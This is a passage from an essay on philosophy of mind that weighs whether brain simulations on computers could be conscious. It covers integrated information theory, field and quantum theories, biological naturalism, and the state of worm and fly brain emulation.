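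The mapmaker raises a related problem. If dividing physical states into symbols always takes a conscious interpreter, the brain might seem to need a little person inside it to interpret its neurons. Lerchner replies that the mapmaker is the whole organism, whose metabolism sorts its surroundings into separate states without anyone choosing. This avoids the little person, but it means a physical system can sort states without an outside interpreter, so he needs another reason why a computer can't. His reason is that computers lack the physical processes of a living body. That is a claim about what consciousness requires, which his argument was supposed to avoid.

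### Integrated information theory and ordinary computers

Defenders of integrated information theory (IIT) accept that a computer has a causal structure of its own, but think it lacks the integration that consciousness requires. A system is integrated if dividing it into parts would destroy some of what it does as a whole. To test this, you imagine cutting the connections from one part to another and replacing the signals with random noise.

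In the two-part device, noise on the connection from y to x makes the next value of x random, and noise on the connection from x to y does the same to y, so every cut does damage. In a chain where A affects B and B affects C, nothing runs from C back to A or B, so a cut in that direction does no damage. IIT scores a system by its least damaging cut, so the chain scores zero, as does any other circuit without loops, however large. The full calculation is much longer because it considers both causes and effects for every group of parts.

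An ordinary computer does have loops, because it stores results in memory and uses them in later calculations. But each transistor connects directly to only a few others, and most memory cells can affect one another only through a narrow channel to the processor. The computer could be divided in many places with little effect on how its parts influence one another. According to IIT, it therefore contains many tiny integrated clusters and no large one. Under the theory's exclusion rule, only the most integrated of several overlapping systems is conscious, so the clusters can't add up to a bigger mind.

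The program makes little difference to this result. A program is a pattern of voltages in the computer's memory, so replacing a payroll program with a brain simulation changes the voltages but not the wiring. This is why defenders of IIT reject premise 4, as Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and Christof Koch did in *Consciousness: here, there and everywhere?* (2015).

In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues took a system of four on-off units and designed a basic computer, also made of on-off units, that simulates it exactly. By IIT's calculations, the four units form one integrated whole, but the computer, which has many more units, divides into small clusters whichever four-unit system it simulates.

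IIT doesn't require living tissue, though. Engineers could build a machine with a separate physical part for each neuron, connected as the neurons are. Such a machine could be highly integrated, and so highly conscious, while a program following the same rules would not be. If IIT is right, the argument from flocks and water fails for software but might succeed for hardware built this way. Lerchner is less hopeful about brain-like chips, because he thinks someone still has to decide which of their electrical charges count as states.

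In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that, under the theory, a large enough grid of simple logic gates could score higher than a human brain while doing nothing that looks intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Critics took this as a reason to reject the theory, and anyone who agrees has less reason to trust its conclusion about computers.

### Unfolding a loop

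The best-known argument against IIT concerns what experiments could ever show. In *The unfolding argument* (2019), Doerig, Schurger and colleagues start from the fact that engineers can replace a circuit that has loops with one that has none, and get the same outputs. To unfold the two-part device, you build a separate pair of parts for every step:

x0, y0 → x1, y1 → x2, y2 → ...

The first pair determines the second, the second determines the third, and no signal returns to an earlier pair. Unfolding ten steps takes 11 pairs. To unfold one second of activity in a brain with 100 billion neurons, in steps of a thousandth of a second, you would need about 100 trillion artificial neurons. Nobody will build that, but the argument only requires that it be possible.

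An unfolded brain would produce the same button presses and reports as the original. According to IIT, the original is conscious and the unfolded one isn't, because a circuit without loops scores zero. But as with Chalmers's silicon chips, no test that relies on what people say and do could detect the difference. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories like IIT are either false or impossible to test.

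Defenders of IIT answer that scientists can test the theory on people, whose reports they have good reason to trust, instead of on unfolded brains. For instance, they can compare brain activity in waking and dreamless sleep. If the theory does well there, they can extend it to systems whose reports they can't trust. Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun made a similar reply in 2020. This is a reasonable way to use a theory, but going from human brains to unfolded circuits or computers is a large extrapolation, and a rival theory might fit the human evidence equally well.

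The unfolding argument is also a problem for many functionalists. Chalmers's principle requires the same organisation at the level of neurons, not only the same outputs. So it also distinguishes between some systems whose reports would always be identical.

### A test of whether the states are the system's own

Kanai and Ma agree with Lerchner that labels can't make a machine conscious, and with IIT that the relevant structure must belong to the machine itself. They propose two requirements for a machine to have a brain's organisation.

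The states we describe must be real states of the machine. If we group many physical states as "x is 1", being in that group must affect what the machine does next. The current group, the input and any outside interference must together determine which group comes next. Renaming the variables must not change the causal structure.

The machine must also respond correctly to interventions, including those on its internal parts. If you change one part, the others must change as the corresponding parts of the brain would.

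The two-part system shows how this works. Start with x and y at 0 and keep the input at 0. The output stays at 0. Now reach in and set y to 1 once. The two values swap back and forth, so the output runs 0, 1, 0, 1. If you hold y at 1 instead, the output changes to 1 at the next step and stays there. Kanai and Ma compare four machines that can all produce the system's normal output:

- A recurrent machine has one physical register, or storage place, for x and another for y, and each affects the other. Setting or holding the y register has exactly the effects just described. The machine passes, and its registers could be silicon or any other stable medium.
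- An unfolded circuit gives the right outputs for as many steps as it has pairs of parts. It even responds correctly if you set y to 1 at a single step. But to hold y at 1, you have to hold a different part at every step, because no single part is y throughout. The circuit fails if the organisation that matters includes a part that persists.
- A lookup table lists the correct output for every possible series of inputs. For ten steps, there are 1,024 of these. Nothing in the table does what y does, so there is nothing to set. You could decide that certain entries represent y, but that would be only your label.
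- A recording plays back the outputs of one earlier run. If you change the input, it plays the same outputs anyway.

Putnam's rock fails too. If you warm it in the second minute, nothing makes it move to the state that the automaton's rules require.

This gives Kanai and Ma an answer to the unfolding argument. The two circuits have the same outputs, but an engineer could open them up and measure the difference inside, so the difference is real and scientists can study it. Those measurements wouldn't show that the difference matters for experience, since the reports would still be the same.

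A 1989 puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin tests the second requirement further. He imagined a machine called Olympia, which goes through one fixed run much as a recording does. Spare machinery beside it would take over if the input were different. Olympia would respond correctly to any input, and so seems to run the program, only when the spare machinery is connected. But that machinery never moves during the actual run, so it is hard to believe that connecting it could make Olympia conscious.

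Kanai and Ma reply that every part that carries the organisation must be at work at every step of the normal run. In the recurrent machine, the y register meets this requirement, and it would also respond to an intervention. On their view, adding idle parts to a recording therefore can't turn it into a mind.

### What follows for a program

Kanai and Ma prove that if consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, and a machine has the same organisation as a conscious brain, then the machine is conscious in the same way. They acknowledge that the proof follows almost immediately from their definitions. The difficult part is establishing the two conditions, and Kanai and Ma don't claim to have established either. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on metabolism or an electromagnetic field can accept the theorem and reject the first condition.

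No machine will match a brain perfectly, so they also give an approximate version. It assumes that there is some fixed number L for which:

difference in experience ≤ L × difference in organisation

If this holds, a machine that is close enough to a brain has nearly the same experiences. But it might not hold, because in the equation for vividness that Mogensen discusses, a tiny change near the threshold makes a vivid experience disappear, which no fixed L allows.

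Kanai and Ma disagree with IIT about which parts of a computer to consider. IIT's defenders usually start with its transistors and logic gates. Kanai and Ma think this choice reflects our habit of classifying the machine as a digital computer, and that the system's own units might be combinations of many hardware elements. They also don't assume exclusion, so they allow that a simulated brain could be conscious at its own scale, whatever is true of the transistors. A defender of IIT can answer that transistors affect one another however we classify them. IIT also has a definite method for choosing the scale, while Kanai and Ma acknowledge that they don't have one yet.

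They leave open whether an ordinary computer passes their test. The two-part system shows why this is hard to decide. Suppose a program keeps x and y in two memory cells. If you change the y cell between steps, every later output is what it should be, just as in the recurrent machine. The program therefore seems to pass if you look only at whole steps.

Within a step, however, changing the x cell after the processor has copied x doesn't affect the next value of y. The x cell also never acts on the y cell directly, only through the processor. If whole steps are the right scale and indirect influence counts, a brain simulation on an ordinary computer could have the brain's organisation. But if consciousness depends on how the physical parts act on one another at every moment, the simulation would need a different kind of computer to be conscious.

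## Theories that tie consciousness to fields, quantum events or living matter

On some theories, consciousness depends on a particular physical thing in the brain, and a computer that calculates what this thing does still doesn't have it. If one of these theories is right, consciousness is like wetness, and premise 4 is false however accurate the simulation is. The main candidates for this physical thing are the brain's electromagnetic field, quantum events inside its cells, and life itself.

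### The field as the conscious thing

When you look at a tomato, some neurons respond to its colour and others to its shape, but you see one round red object. Neuroscientists call explaining how this happens the binding problem. McFadden (2020), in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field*, argues that signals between neurons can't explain it. His example is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The gate combines two pieces of information, but the output appears after the inputs, which may have changed by then. Neurons also combine signals one step after another, so no single physical state holds everything at once. A field does, in McFadden's view, because its strength at any point depends on all the charges around it. He concludes that consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field.

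This argument assumes that a unified experience needs a unified physical thing, which isn't obvious. It also overestimates how much information a field holds at one point. If two groups of neurons contribute 2 and 3 units to the field at some point, the total is 5, but contributions of 1 and 4 would give the same total. McFadden compares the field to a television signal that a thousand phones can pick up in different places, but a phone can separate the channels only because it follows the signal over time and broadcasters use different frequencies. Anything that reads the brain's field would also need measurements from many moments or many points, so the field's information is spread out too.

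McFadden's main evidence concerns synchrony. The fields of many neurons add up to a strong field only if the neurons fire together, so he predicts that consciousness correlates more with synchronised firing than with the rate of firing. He cites an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. In the first two visual areas of the cortex, whether the monkey perceived the dot was related to slower fluctuations in the local field, which probably come from synchronised neurons, but not to the firing of neurons.

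Synchrony would matter even if neurons communicated only through synapses. The leaky neuron described earlier has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a threshold 15 millivolts above rest. If ten inputs of 2 millivolts each arrive together, the voltage rises by 20 millivolts and the neuron fires. If they arrive 10 milliseconds apart, most of each input leaks away before the next few arrive, and the voltage never gets more than about 5 millivolts above rest. McFadden knows that neurons can detect coincidences in this way, but sees no reason why conscious processing should need it more than unconscious processing does. He may be right, but that only leaves the link between synchrony and consciousness unexplained, which is weak evidence for a field.

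Patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated are harder for the field theory to explain. In some experiments they seem to have two streams of consciousness, although the skull still contains one continuous field. McFadden answers that a neuron's field fades quickly, reaching only about 80 micrometres and at most 200 other neurons, so chains of synchronised neurons have to relay the pattern across the brain, and the surgery cuts these chains. But if so, nerve fibres rather than the field bind the two halves of an ordinary brain together.

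Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, defends a different version, in which an experience is identical with a certain spatial pattern in the field. She originally suggested that the field makes neurons fire, and that this is how consciousness causes behaviour. She later objected that the field from a patch of cortex weakens with the cube of the distance, so the patterns in most of the brain are too far from the neurons that control movement to affect them directly. She concluded that consciousness doesn't directly cause voluntary actions at all. Part of her evidence was that misleading feedback after a movement can change when people think they decided to move.

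This gave Pockett a way to look for the difference between conscious and unconscious fields. If starting a movement is unconscious, the fields of the motor areas must lack something that conscious fields have. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells, but the motor areas have no layer 4, which changes the three-dimensional shape of their fields. Pockett proposes that conscious fields need the shape that layer 4 gives them. But layer 4 also receives much of the brain's sensory input, so someone who thinks consciousness depends on wiring could explain the same difference without fields.

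McFadden and Pockett disagree about what the field does. In *The conscious electromagnetic information field theory* (2002), McFadden identified consciousness with the part of the field that influences motor neurons, but Pockett thinks hardly any of the field can influence them. Lindahl notes in *Consciousness & Neural Force Fields* (2016) that theorists also disagree about whether the field is consciousness or something consciousness depends on.

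### Evidence that fields affect neurons

The experiments on ephaptic coupling show that fields can shift the timing of spikes, and perhaps carry waves of activity through brain tissue. McFadden calls it "a small step" from the evidence that neurons communicate through fields to his theory, but it is a large one. Nitric oxide also affects how neurons fire, and nobody concludes from this that consciousness is made of nitric oxide, so the effect of fields on firing isn't enough to show that consciousness is made of fields.

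The same problem affects the evidence from magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head changes what people see or do. McFadden uses this evidence to answer critics who ask why everyday fields don't disturb our thoughts. He says those fields have the wrong frequency and strength, but a suitable field does have an effect. However, the coil also makes neurons fire, so we would expect it to change experience even if experience depended only on firing. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter would have to change the field while leaving every spike the same, or the reverse. If people's reports depend on spikes, changing only the field would leave the reports the same whether or not the experience changed.

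### Gold and mica in the visual cortex

In the 1950s, researchers tested an early field theory proposed by Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, which studies how people perceive wholes. According to *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind* (Jones, 2013), Köhler held that electric currents spread through the visual cortex in the same layout as the image a person sees, with dense current for a figure and a sharp change in current for its outline.

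If Köhler was right, distorting the currents should distort what an animal sees. In 1951 Karl Lashley, Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes put gold on and into the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold is an excellent conductor and should have short-circuited the currents, but the monkeys could still tell apart the visual patterns they had learned. In 1955 Roger Sperry and colleagues made many small cuts in the visual cortex of cats and inserted tantalum wire. In a companion experiment, they inserted plates of mica, an insulator that should have blocked the currents. The cats' ability to recognise patterns remained largely intact. Most neuroscientists took these results to refute Köhler's theory.

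Defenders of newer theories don't think the experiments apply to those theories. Pockett accepts that Lashley and Sperry disproved Köhler's theory of currents, but says her own theory concerns the ordinary local fields that synapses produce. Jones repeats a reply from Pockett and the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet that fields could have arched over the obstacles.

Pockett's reply is better than the one about arching. In brain tissue, a stronger field drives a proportionally stronger current, so an obstacle that diverts the current also changes the field nearby. Inside a piece of gold, the field is close to zero. An experience that was a single pattern across the whole visual field should therefore have changed noticeably. A theory like Pockett's requires only patterns a few millimetres across, and many of these could have survived between the pieces of metal. But the patterns next to the metal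 must have changed, and the animals apparently still managed well. Animals also can't describe what they see, so a cat that picks the right triangle might still see it with a dent in one side.

Libet proposed a cleaner test on people. When surgeons have to remove a piece of sensory cortex anyway, they could first cut all its connections to the rest of the brain, leave it in place and stimulate it. If the patient reported a new experience, the report could not have depended on nerve fibres from that piece. Nobody appears to have done this. A positive result would be remarkable, but critics would want strong evidence that the surgeon had cut every connection.

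### Simulating a field

A program can calculate the brain's electromagnetic field, as the section on neural rules explained, but the result is a list of numbers. The computer's real electromagnetic field comes from currents that switch on and off billions of times a second, and its shape depends on where engineers put the wires. Moving a simulated neuron's voltage to another memory address would change that real field without changing the simulated brain. So if consciousness is a particular electromagnetic field, running the rules for neurons and fields won't produce it, however well the program predicts what the brain does.

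This also undermines McFadden's claim that conventional computers had shown no general intelligence by 2020 because they lack a suitable field. His example of such intelligence is working out how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle, but chatbots now routinely give sensible instructions for problems like this. His theory also gives no reason to expect a limit on what computers can do. The equations for electromagnetic fields are well known, and McFadden himself says a conventional computer could calculate how a magnet arranges iron filings. A computer could also calculate how the brain's field affects its neurons, and so reproduce the intelligent behaviour without the field.

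Suppose engineers record the field in the brain of someone tasting coffee and use electrodes to reproduce it exactly in a tank of salt water. If the experience is identical with the field pattern, as Pockett holds, the taste of coffee should occur in the tank, although nothing there reacts to anything and no one is there to report it. McFadden can avoid this strange result because he requires a conscious field to influence a motor system. But then consciousness depends partly on the field's causal role, and a functionalist will ask why something else couldn't play that role.

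### Penrose's argument that the brain can't be computed

The physicist Roger Penrose rejects premise 3. Field theorists and most biological naturalists can allow that a computer might predict everything a brain does. Penrose thinks no computer can, because mathematicians understand things that no program could establish. He bases this on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem, which implies that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic whose proofs a computer could check leaves some true statements unprovable.

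Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) gives a version about programs that never stop. For example, a program that searches for an odd number equal to the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and we can see why. Penrose supposes that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for recognising such cases, and that A is never wrong. Given a program's number q and an input n, A stops only if it has established that program q never stops on input n.

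1. Give A the same number twice, so that it examines what program n does with the input n. A now takes a single number, so it is itself one of the programs. Call its number k.
2. Run A on k and k. This is the same as running program k on the input k.
3. If this run stopped, A would have established that program k never stops on k. But program k would just have stopped on k, so A would be wrong.
4. A is never wrong, so the run never stops, and A never establishes that fact.

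But we have just established it, so A did not contain all our methods. Penrose concludes that no program mathematicians could know to be reliable captures what they do, and that their brains must use some physical process that no computer can calculate.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that A is never wrong and that we know this. A complete simulation of a mathematician's brain would have billions of neurons, so nobody could check that it was reliable, and it probably wouldn't be, since real mathematicians publish false proofs. A program that reproduces a fallible mathematician doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem. Penrose has replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes and that the argument is about their ideal reasoning, but most logicians and philosophers who have examined the argument reject it. The argument also concerns mathematical understanding, so it needs a further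 claim to apply to experiences such as the taste of coffee. Penrose's further claim is that understanding requires awareness.

### Collapse in microtubules

Since known physics seemed to Penrose to be computable, he looked for the missing process where physics is incomplete. A quantum object can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. When someone measures it, they find only one. Physicists disagree about what happens in between. Penrose proposes that gravity ends the superposition, or "collapses" it, after a time of about:

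time = ħ / E

Here ħ is a constant of quantum physics, about 10^−34 joule-seconds, and E measures how much the two states differ in their gravity. An electron would take far too long to collapse by itself, while a cat would collapse almost at once. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, the period of a fast brain rhythm, would require an E of about 4 × 10^−33 joules.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes of protein that serve as scaffolding and transport tracks in cells. In the theory that he and Penrose developed in the 1990s, proteins in the microtubules of many neurons enter a shared superposition. When the superposition collapses, there is a moment of experience, and the outcome of the collapse is neither random nor computable. Liver cells and oak trees also contain microtubules, so the theory has to explain what is special about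 those in neurons.

Most physicists doubt that such a superposition could last long enough. When something in a superposition disturbs its surroundings, its two states stop acting as one combined state. This is called decoherence, and a warm, wet brain is full of molecules to disturb. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10^−13 seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues answered in 2002 that Tegmark had used the wrong model, and their corrected figure was between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. Even the longest of these times is only 1/250 of the 25 milliseconds needed for a collapse. Hameroff and his colleagues suggested that ordered water and a supply of energy from the cell could protect the superposition for longer, but nobody has measured one lasting 25 milliseconds in a living neuron.

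Newer experiments give the theory some support, but mostly on points that could be true even if the theory is false. In 2024 a group led by Michael Wiest at Wellesley College gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules and then an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about 69 seconds longer than usual to lose consciousness, judging by when they stopped turning themselves upright. This suggests that microtubules are involved in how the gas works, but it doesn't show that the process is quantum, since microtubules also help neurons in non-quantum ways. Another team reported the same year that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules absorb and emit ultraviolet light collectively. That is a real quantum effect in warm protein, but it isn't the kind the theory requires, a superposition of masses that could collapse under gravity.

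The collapse itself has fared worse in experiments. In one simple version, collapsing particles jiggle and give off faint radiation. Researchers looked for this radiation with a detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, and their results, published in 2021, ruled that version out. Penrose says his own version need not produce any radiation, so these results don't rule it out, but it is harder to test.

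If Penrose and Hameroff are right, a simulated brain's behaviour would gradually go wrong, at least when it had to understand something. The quantum computers that companies are building wouldn't help, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything they can, though often far more slowly. The simulation would have to use the unknown physics itself. Until someone finds evidence of that physics, Penrose's view is a weak reason to doubt premise 3.

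### Biological naturalism

Searle called his view biological naturalism and held that brains cause consciousness as stomachs cause digestion. But he left open whether a different chemistry could cause it too, so he didn't claim that life is necessary.

Seth uses the same name for a stronger thesis, that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He adds that life need not be based on carbon and that he isn't proposing a special vital substance. Part of his case is an attack on the idea that mental processes can move freely between materials. A computer has scale separation, the clean cut-off that Sandberg and Bostrom hoped to find in the brain, so someone who knows its current bits can predict the next ones just as well without the exact voltages:

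P(next bits | current bits, voltages) = P(next bits | current bits)

Researchers can test whether a similar equation holds for a brain, with firing patterns in place of bits and cell chemistry in place of voltages. Seth expects it often won't, because evolution reuses the same parts for many jobs. He cites work suggesting that some neurons fire partly to protect themselves from harmful forms of oxygen that build up inside them. Two neurons with identical inputs might therefore fire differently if more of this oxygen has built up in one than in the other.

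If the equation fails, a simulation of spikes alone will be inaccurate. But a programmer can add the harmful oxygen to the model, just as people who simulate ants added collisions when they found that collisions mattered. The failure would show that the simulation needs more detail, without showing that a more detailed one would lack experience.

Seth also argues from energy use, drawing on what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation. Software can outlast any particular machine because computers use energy to keep every 1 a 1. Brains are very energy-efficient, so they probably can't do this, and whatever they compute may be inseparable from the particular tissue that does it, in which case the computation would end when the tissue dies. This is a good reason to think nobody could copy a mind from one brain to another as easily as a file. But an engineer with plenty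 of electricity could still simulate the unreliable tissue on a reliable machine. Seth answers that the simulation would perform different computations and might not be exact, and a functionalist will ask whether those differences affect experience.

Seth's positive case starts from predictive processing, the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and uses the errors to improve its predictions. Seth thinks the most basic predictions concern the body and help keep temperature, blood chemistry and so on within the limits an animal needs to stay alive. He takes emotions to be how this regulation feels. The same need to stay alive extends down to single cells, which continually rebuild themselves. On this view, experience grows out of a living thing's effort to stay alive, which a program has no need to make.

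Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks relying so heavily on prediction is probably a mistake. Prediction seems an odd basis for a claim about living matter, since engineers write prediction programs all the time. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects more broadly that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. A robot can monitor its battery, predict when it will run down and go to a charger. It can't rebuild its own parts from what it takes in, as a cell does, but Seth would still have to explain why rebuilding parts matters for experience when regulating them doesn't.

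Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and to very simple systems with unexpected abilities. It concludes that nobody can convincingly limit which materials could support consciousness. These cases make it hard to draw a sharp line between life and machinery, though surprising abilities are stronger evidence of intelligence than of experience.

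### Metabolism and energy

Godfrey-Smith has his own reasons for connecting mind with life. *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* begins with the interior of a cell, where molecules in water constantly collide, and the cell keeps itself going by directing this motion. A living thing also has a boundary between itself and everything else, through which it takes in what it needs. Godfrey-Smith thinks this gives it the beginnings of a point of view. He adds that in animals with nervous systems, experience may consist partly of large-scale electrical rhythms that spread through the tissue, as well as messages between particular cells.

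A computer simulating a brain has a power supply but no metabolism, and its circuits don't oscillate in the brain's patterns, although the numbers in its memory do. On Godfrey-Smith's account, it would make sense that subjects of experience are living things. He doesn't prove that experience needs metabolism or these oscillations, but the competing theories lack proof too, so his account is still worth something. But bacteria also have a metabolism and a boundary. If they aren't conscious, life is at most part of what consciousness requires, and the nervous system has to supply the rest. The question for a simulation is then whether what the nervous system supplies could produce consciousness without life.

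The philosopher Paul Thagard presented the argument from energy in a 2022 paper. Any real information processing uses energy, and the amount depends on the material doing the processing, so Thagard concludes that the material matters to minds. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest supercomputers draw 20 megawatts or more, a million times as much. An animal whose brain needed that much power would starve, so the difference would have mattered a great deal in evolution.

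This argument refutes the claim that any material can do what the brain does in any circumstances, but few functionalists make that claim. An electric car and a petrol car use different sources of energy and have very different ranges, but both take you to work. To count against a conscious simulation, the argument would need to show that a machine with the brain's organisation still lacks experience if it uses far more energy than a brain, and the amount of energy gives no reason to think so.

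### Biological computation

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2025), look for a position between functionalism and the view that only living tissue will do. They accept that the brain computes, but think it computes in a way that a digital computer doesn't. Biological computation, as they describe it, has these features:

- **It mixes the discrete and the continuous.** Spikes are separate events, but they occur within voltages, chemical concentrations and fields that vary smoothly and affect when the next spike comes.
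- **Its scales are inseparable.** What happens in an ion channel affects the whole brain, and the state of the whole brain affects the channel, so there is no clean level of software above a level of hardware.
- **Energy shapes it.** A brain has to economise, and this influences how it represents things and what it learns.

A digital program calculates continuous changes in small steps and stores them as symbols. Milinkovic and Aru argue that consciousness may require the physical process itself, in which changing the computation means changing the material.

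This is the clearest of the biological views about what a simulation would lack, so it is also the easiest to question. Noise in the brain hides differences below a certain size, and a digital computer can easily calculate more finely than that. A program can also include influences in both directions between channels and the whole brain. The remaining claim, that the continuous process has to happen physically and not in numbers, is premise 4 again. Milinkovic and Aru make it plausible that the brain doesn't work like a laptop, but that difference need not be what matters for experience.

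### Whether life is necessary

All the systems we are confident are conscious are alive. They also have neurons, consist of carbon compounds and water, descend from other animals, and have dense two-way connections in their brains. Because these features occur together in every known case, those cases alone can't show which of them matter. In 1900, everything that could play chess was alive, but life turned out not to be necessary for playing it.

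Within a living person, though, consciousness comes and goes. In dreamless sleep or under a general anaesthetic, the neurons are still alive and still repair themselves, but they act together differently. The cerebellum contains most of a person's neurons, all of them alive, yet people who lose it remain conscious. So life isn't enough for consciousness, which in these cases varies mostly with the pattern of neural activity. That gives some support to functionalism, but it isn't decisive. Life is present throughout, so these cases can't show whether consciousness requires it.

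The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's post *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. Some biological naturalists think consciousness requires a kind or degree of sophistication in what a system does that computers, as people now build them, can't reach. This view could be proved false if someone builds a computer that does reach it. Others could hold that even a computer that did everything a brain does would have no experience. No behaviour could refute this second view, and its defenders need to explain why living matter contributes something beyond what it does. Schwitzgebel finds neither version entirely compelling.

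Seth's points about cell chemistry and Thagard's about energy use mainly support the first version, because they show how hard it would be to match a brain in other materials. Godfrey-Smith's idea of having a point of view and Seth's idea of having something at stake are attempts to support the second. Both are suggestive, but neither is an argument that life is necessary. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, from a blog about digital minds, begins with a similar complaint, that the view is important but has been poorly supported.

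### Artificial systems that aren't digital computers

Nearly all these views allow for an artificial conscious system, if it is more than a program. Pockett would measure the shape of the brain's conscious fields and build hardware to generate them. In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), she says artificial consciousness will certainly be possible if she is right, but will need a fundamentally different approach from current AI work. McFadden, in *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, also looks to machines that compute with fields, and describes the brain as a hybrid of a field computer and a digital one.

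McFadden thinks someone may already have built a crude example by accident. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip. They started with random circuits, kept the ones that were best at telling two tones apart, varied those and repeated this for about 5,000 generations. The winning circuit worked, but some of its essential parts were not wired to the rest. McFadden says these parts communicated through electromagnetic fields, with help from a radio that the researchers played at night. In Seth's account of the Sussex experiments, some circuits depended on where their components were relative to the chip's power supply, and others on the temperature of the room, so the researcher, Adrian Thompson, tried evolving chips in fridges. In both accounts, the circuits used physical effects that a wiring diagram leaves out, though nobody has suggested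 that the chip was conscious.

Penrose has allowed that a device could be conscious if it used the same non-computable physics as the brain, but nobody knows how to build one. Milinkovic and Aru say their requirements could be met without carbon or living cells. A neuromorphic chip, which has physical parts that behave somewhat like neurons, could meet more of these requirements than a laptop does, especially if its voltages vary continuously. The large-scale rhythms that Godfrey-Smith describes could also occur in such hardware.

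Seth's view is the most restrictive, because he thinks consciousness requires life. He would still accept an artificial system that is "in some relevant sense alive". Laboratories already grow living neurons on chips and connect them to computers. If one of these cultures became conscious, it would be artificial in one sense, but it would give little support to the argument from flocks and water, because its neurons would be real.

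## What brain simulations have reproduced and how success could be judged

Nobody has yet built a faithful simulation of a whole brain, even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Models based on the wiring of a fly's brain can predict some of what it does, and they have passed tests against real animals. Supercomputers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but these mostly show how large a simulation the computers can run.

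### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues contrast an emulation with what they call a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

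Premise 4 requires an emulation. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their report, give the minimum a model needs to qualify:

- It includes nearly all of the brain's neurons.
- Its wiring comes from an accurate connectome, down to the individual synapses.
- It has different types of cell.
- Each neuron is at least as detailed as the leaky integrate-and-fire model.
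- It runs on the timescale of spikes, which is thousandths of a second.

A model that meets these requirements could still be inaccurate. The requirements don't include learning or neuromodulators, although a brain without them would behave very strangely. The report also sets aside the question of consciousness.

### The worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has been much harder to simulate than its size suggests, even though its wiring has been mapped. OpenWorm, a community project started in 2011, built a simulated body and a set of neuron models at several levels of detail. Experimenters had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the modellers borrowed values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues describe its neurons as driving the body without receiving sensory feedback from it.

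BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, does send sensory signals back to the neurons. It simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, each divided into pieces less than two micrometres long, and a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags toward a chemical that attracts it, as real worms do. The modellers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings. They had a computer search for synapse values that reproduced recorded patterns of activity, without strictly requiring each synapse to have the effect its neurotransmitter would suggest. As with the simulated lobster networks, many different sets of values might have worked equally well.

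Another group trained artificial neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from past activity, without modelling how the worm works. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, if the networks keep improving with more data at the same rate.

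The data have many gaps, even for this tiny animal. Researchers have recorded only about half of a worm's neurons at once. No whole-worm simulation includes neuropeptides, although these carry some of the worm's fast signals. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so one worm's wiring may not fit another's activity.

### The fly

The most convincing test of a whole-brain model so far comes from fruit flies. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from the connectome of an adult fly. Every neuron follows the same leaky integrate-and-fire rule. When neuron A fires, the voltage of neuron B changes in proportion to the number of synapses between them:

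change in B's voltage = ± W × number of synapses from A to B

The sign is positive if A's neurotransmitter is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory. W is the same for every synapse in the brain and is the only number the researchers were free to choose. They took the rest from the connectome and from earlier experiments and models, and didn't train the model to produce any behaviour.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar sticks out its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the first segment. When Shiu and colleagues switched on the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulated brain, activity spread and MN9 fired. They then randomly shuffled the connection strengths. MN9 fired in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 out of 100 with shuffled strengths. The result depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the network being large.

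The researchers also tested the model's predictions on living flies. They bred flies in which light switches on one type of neuron, and checked which of 106 types made the proboscis move. The model had predicted that 11 types would, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it had predicted would not, 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 92, because most types don't make the proboscis move, so the 10 successes out of 11 are more impressive than the overall score.

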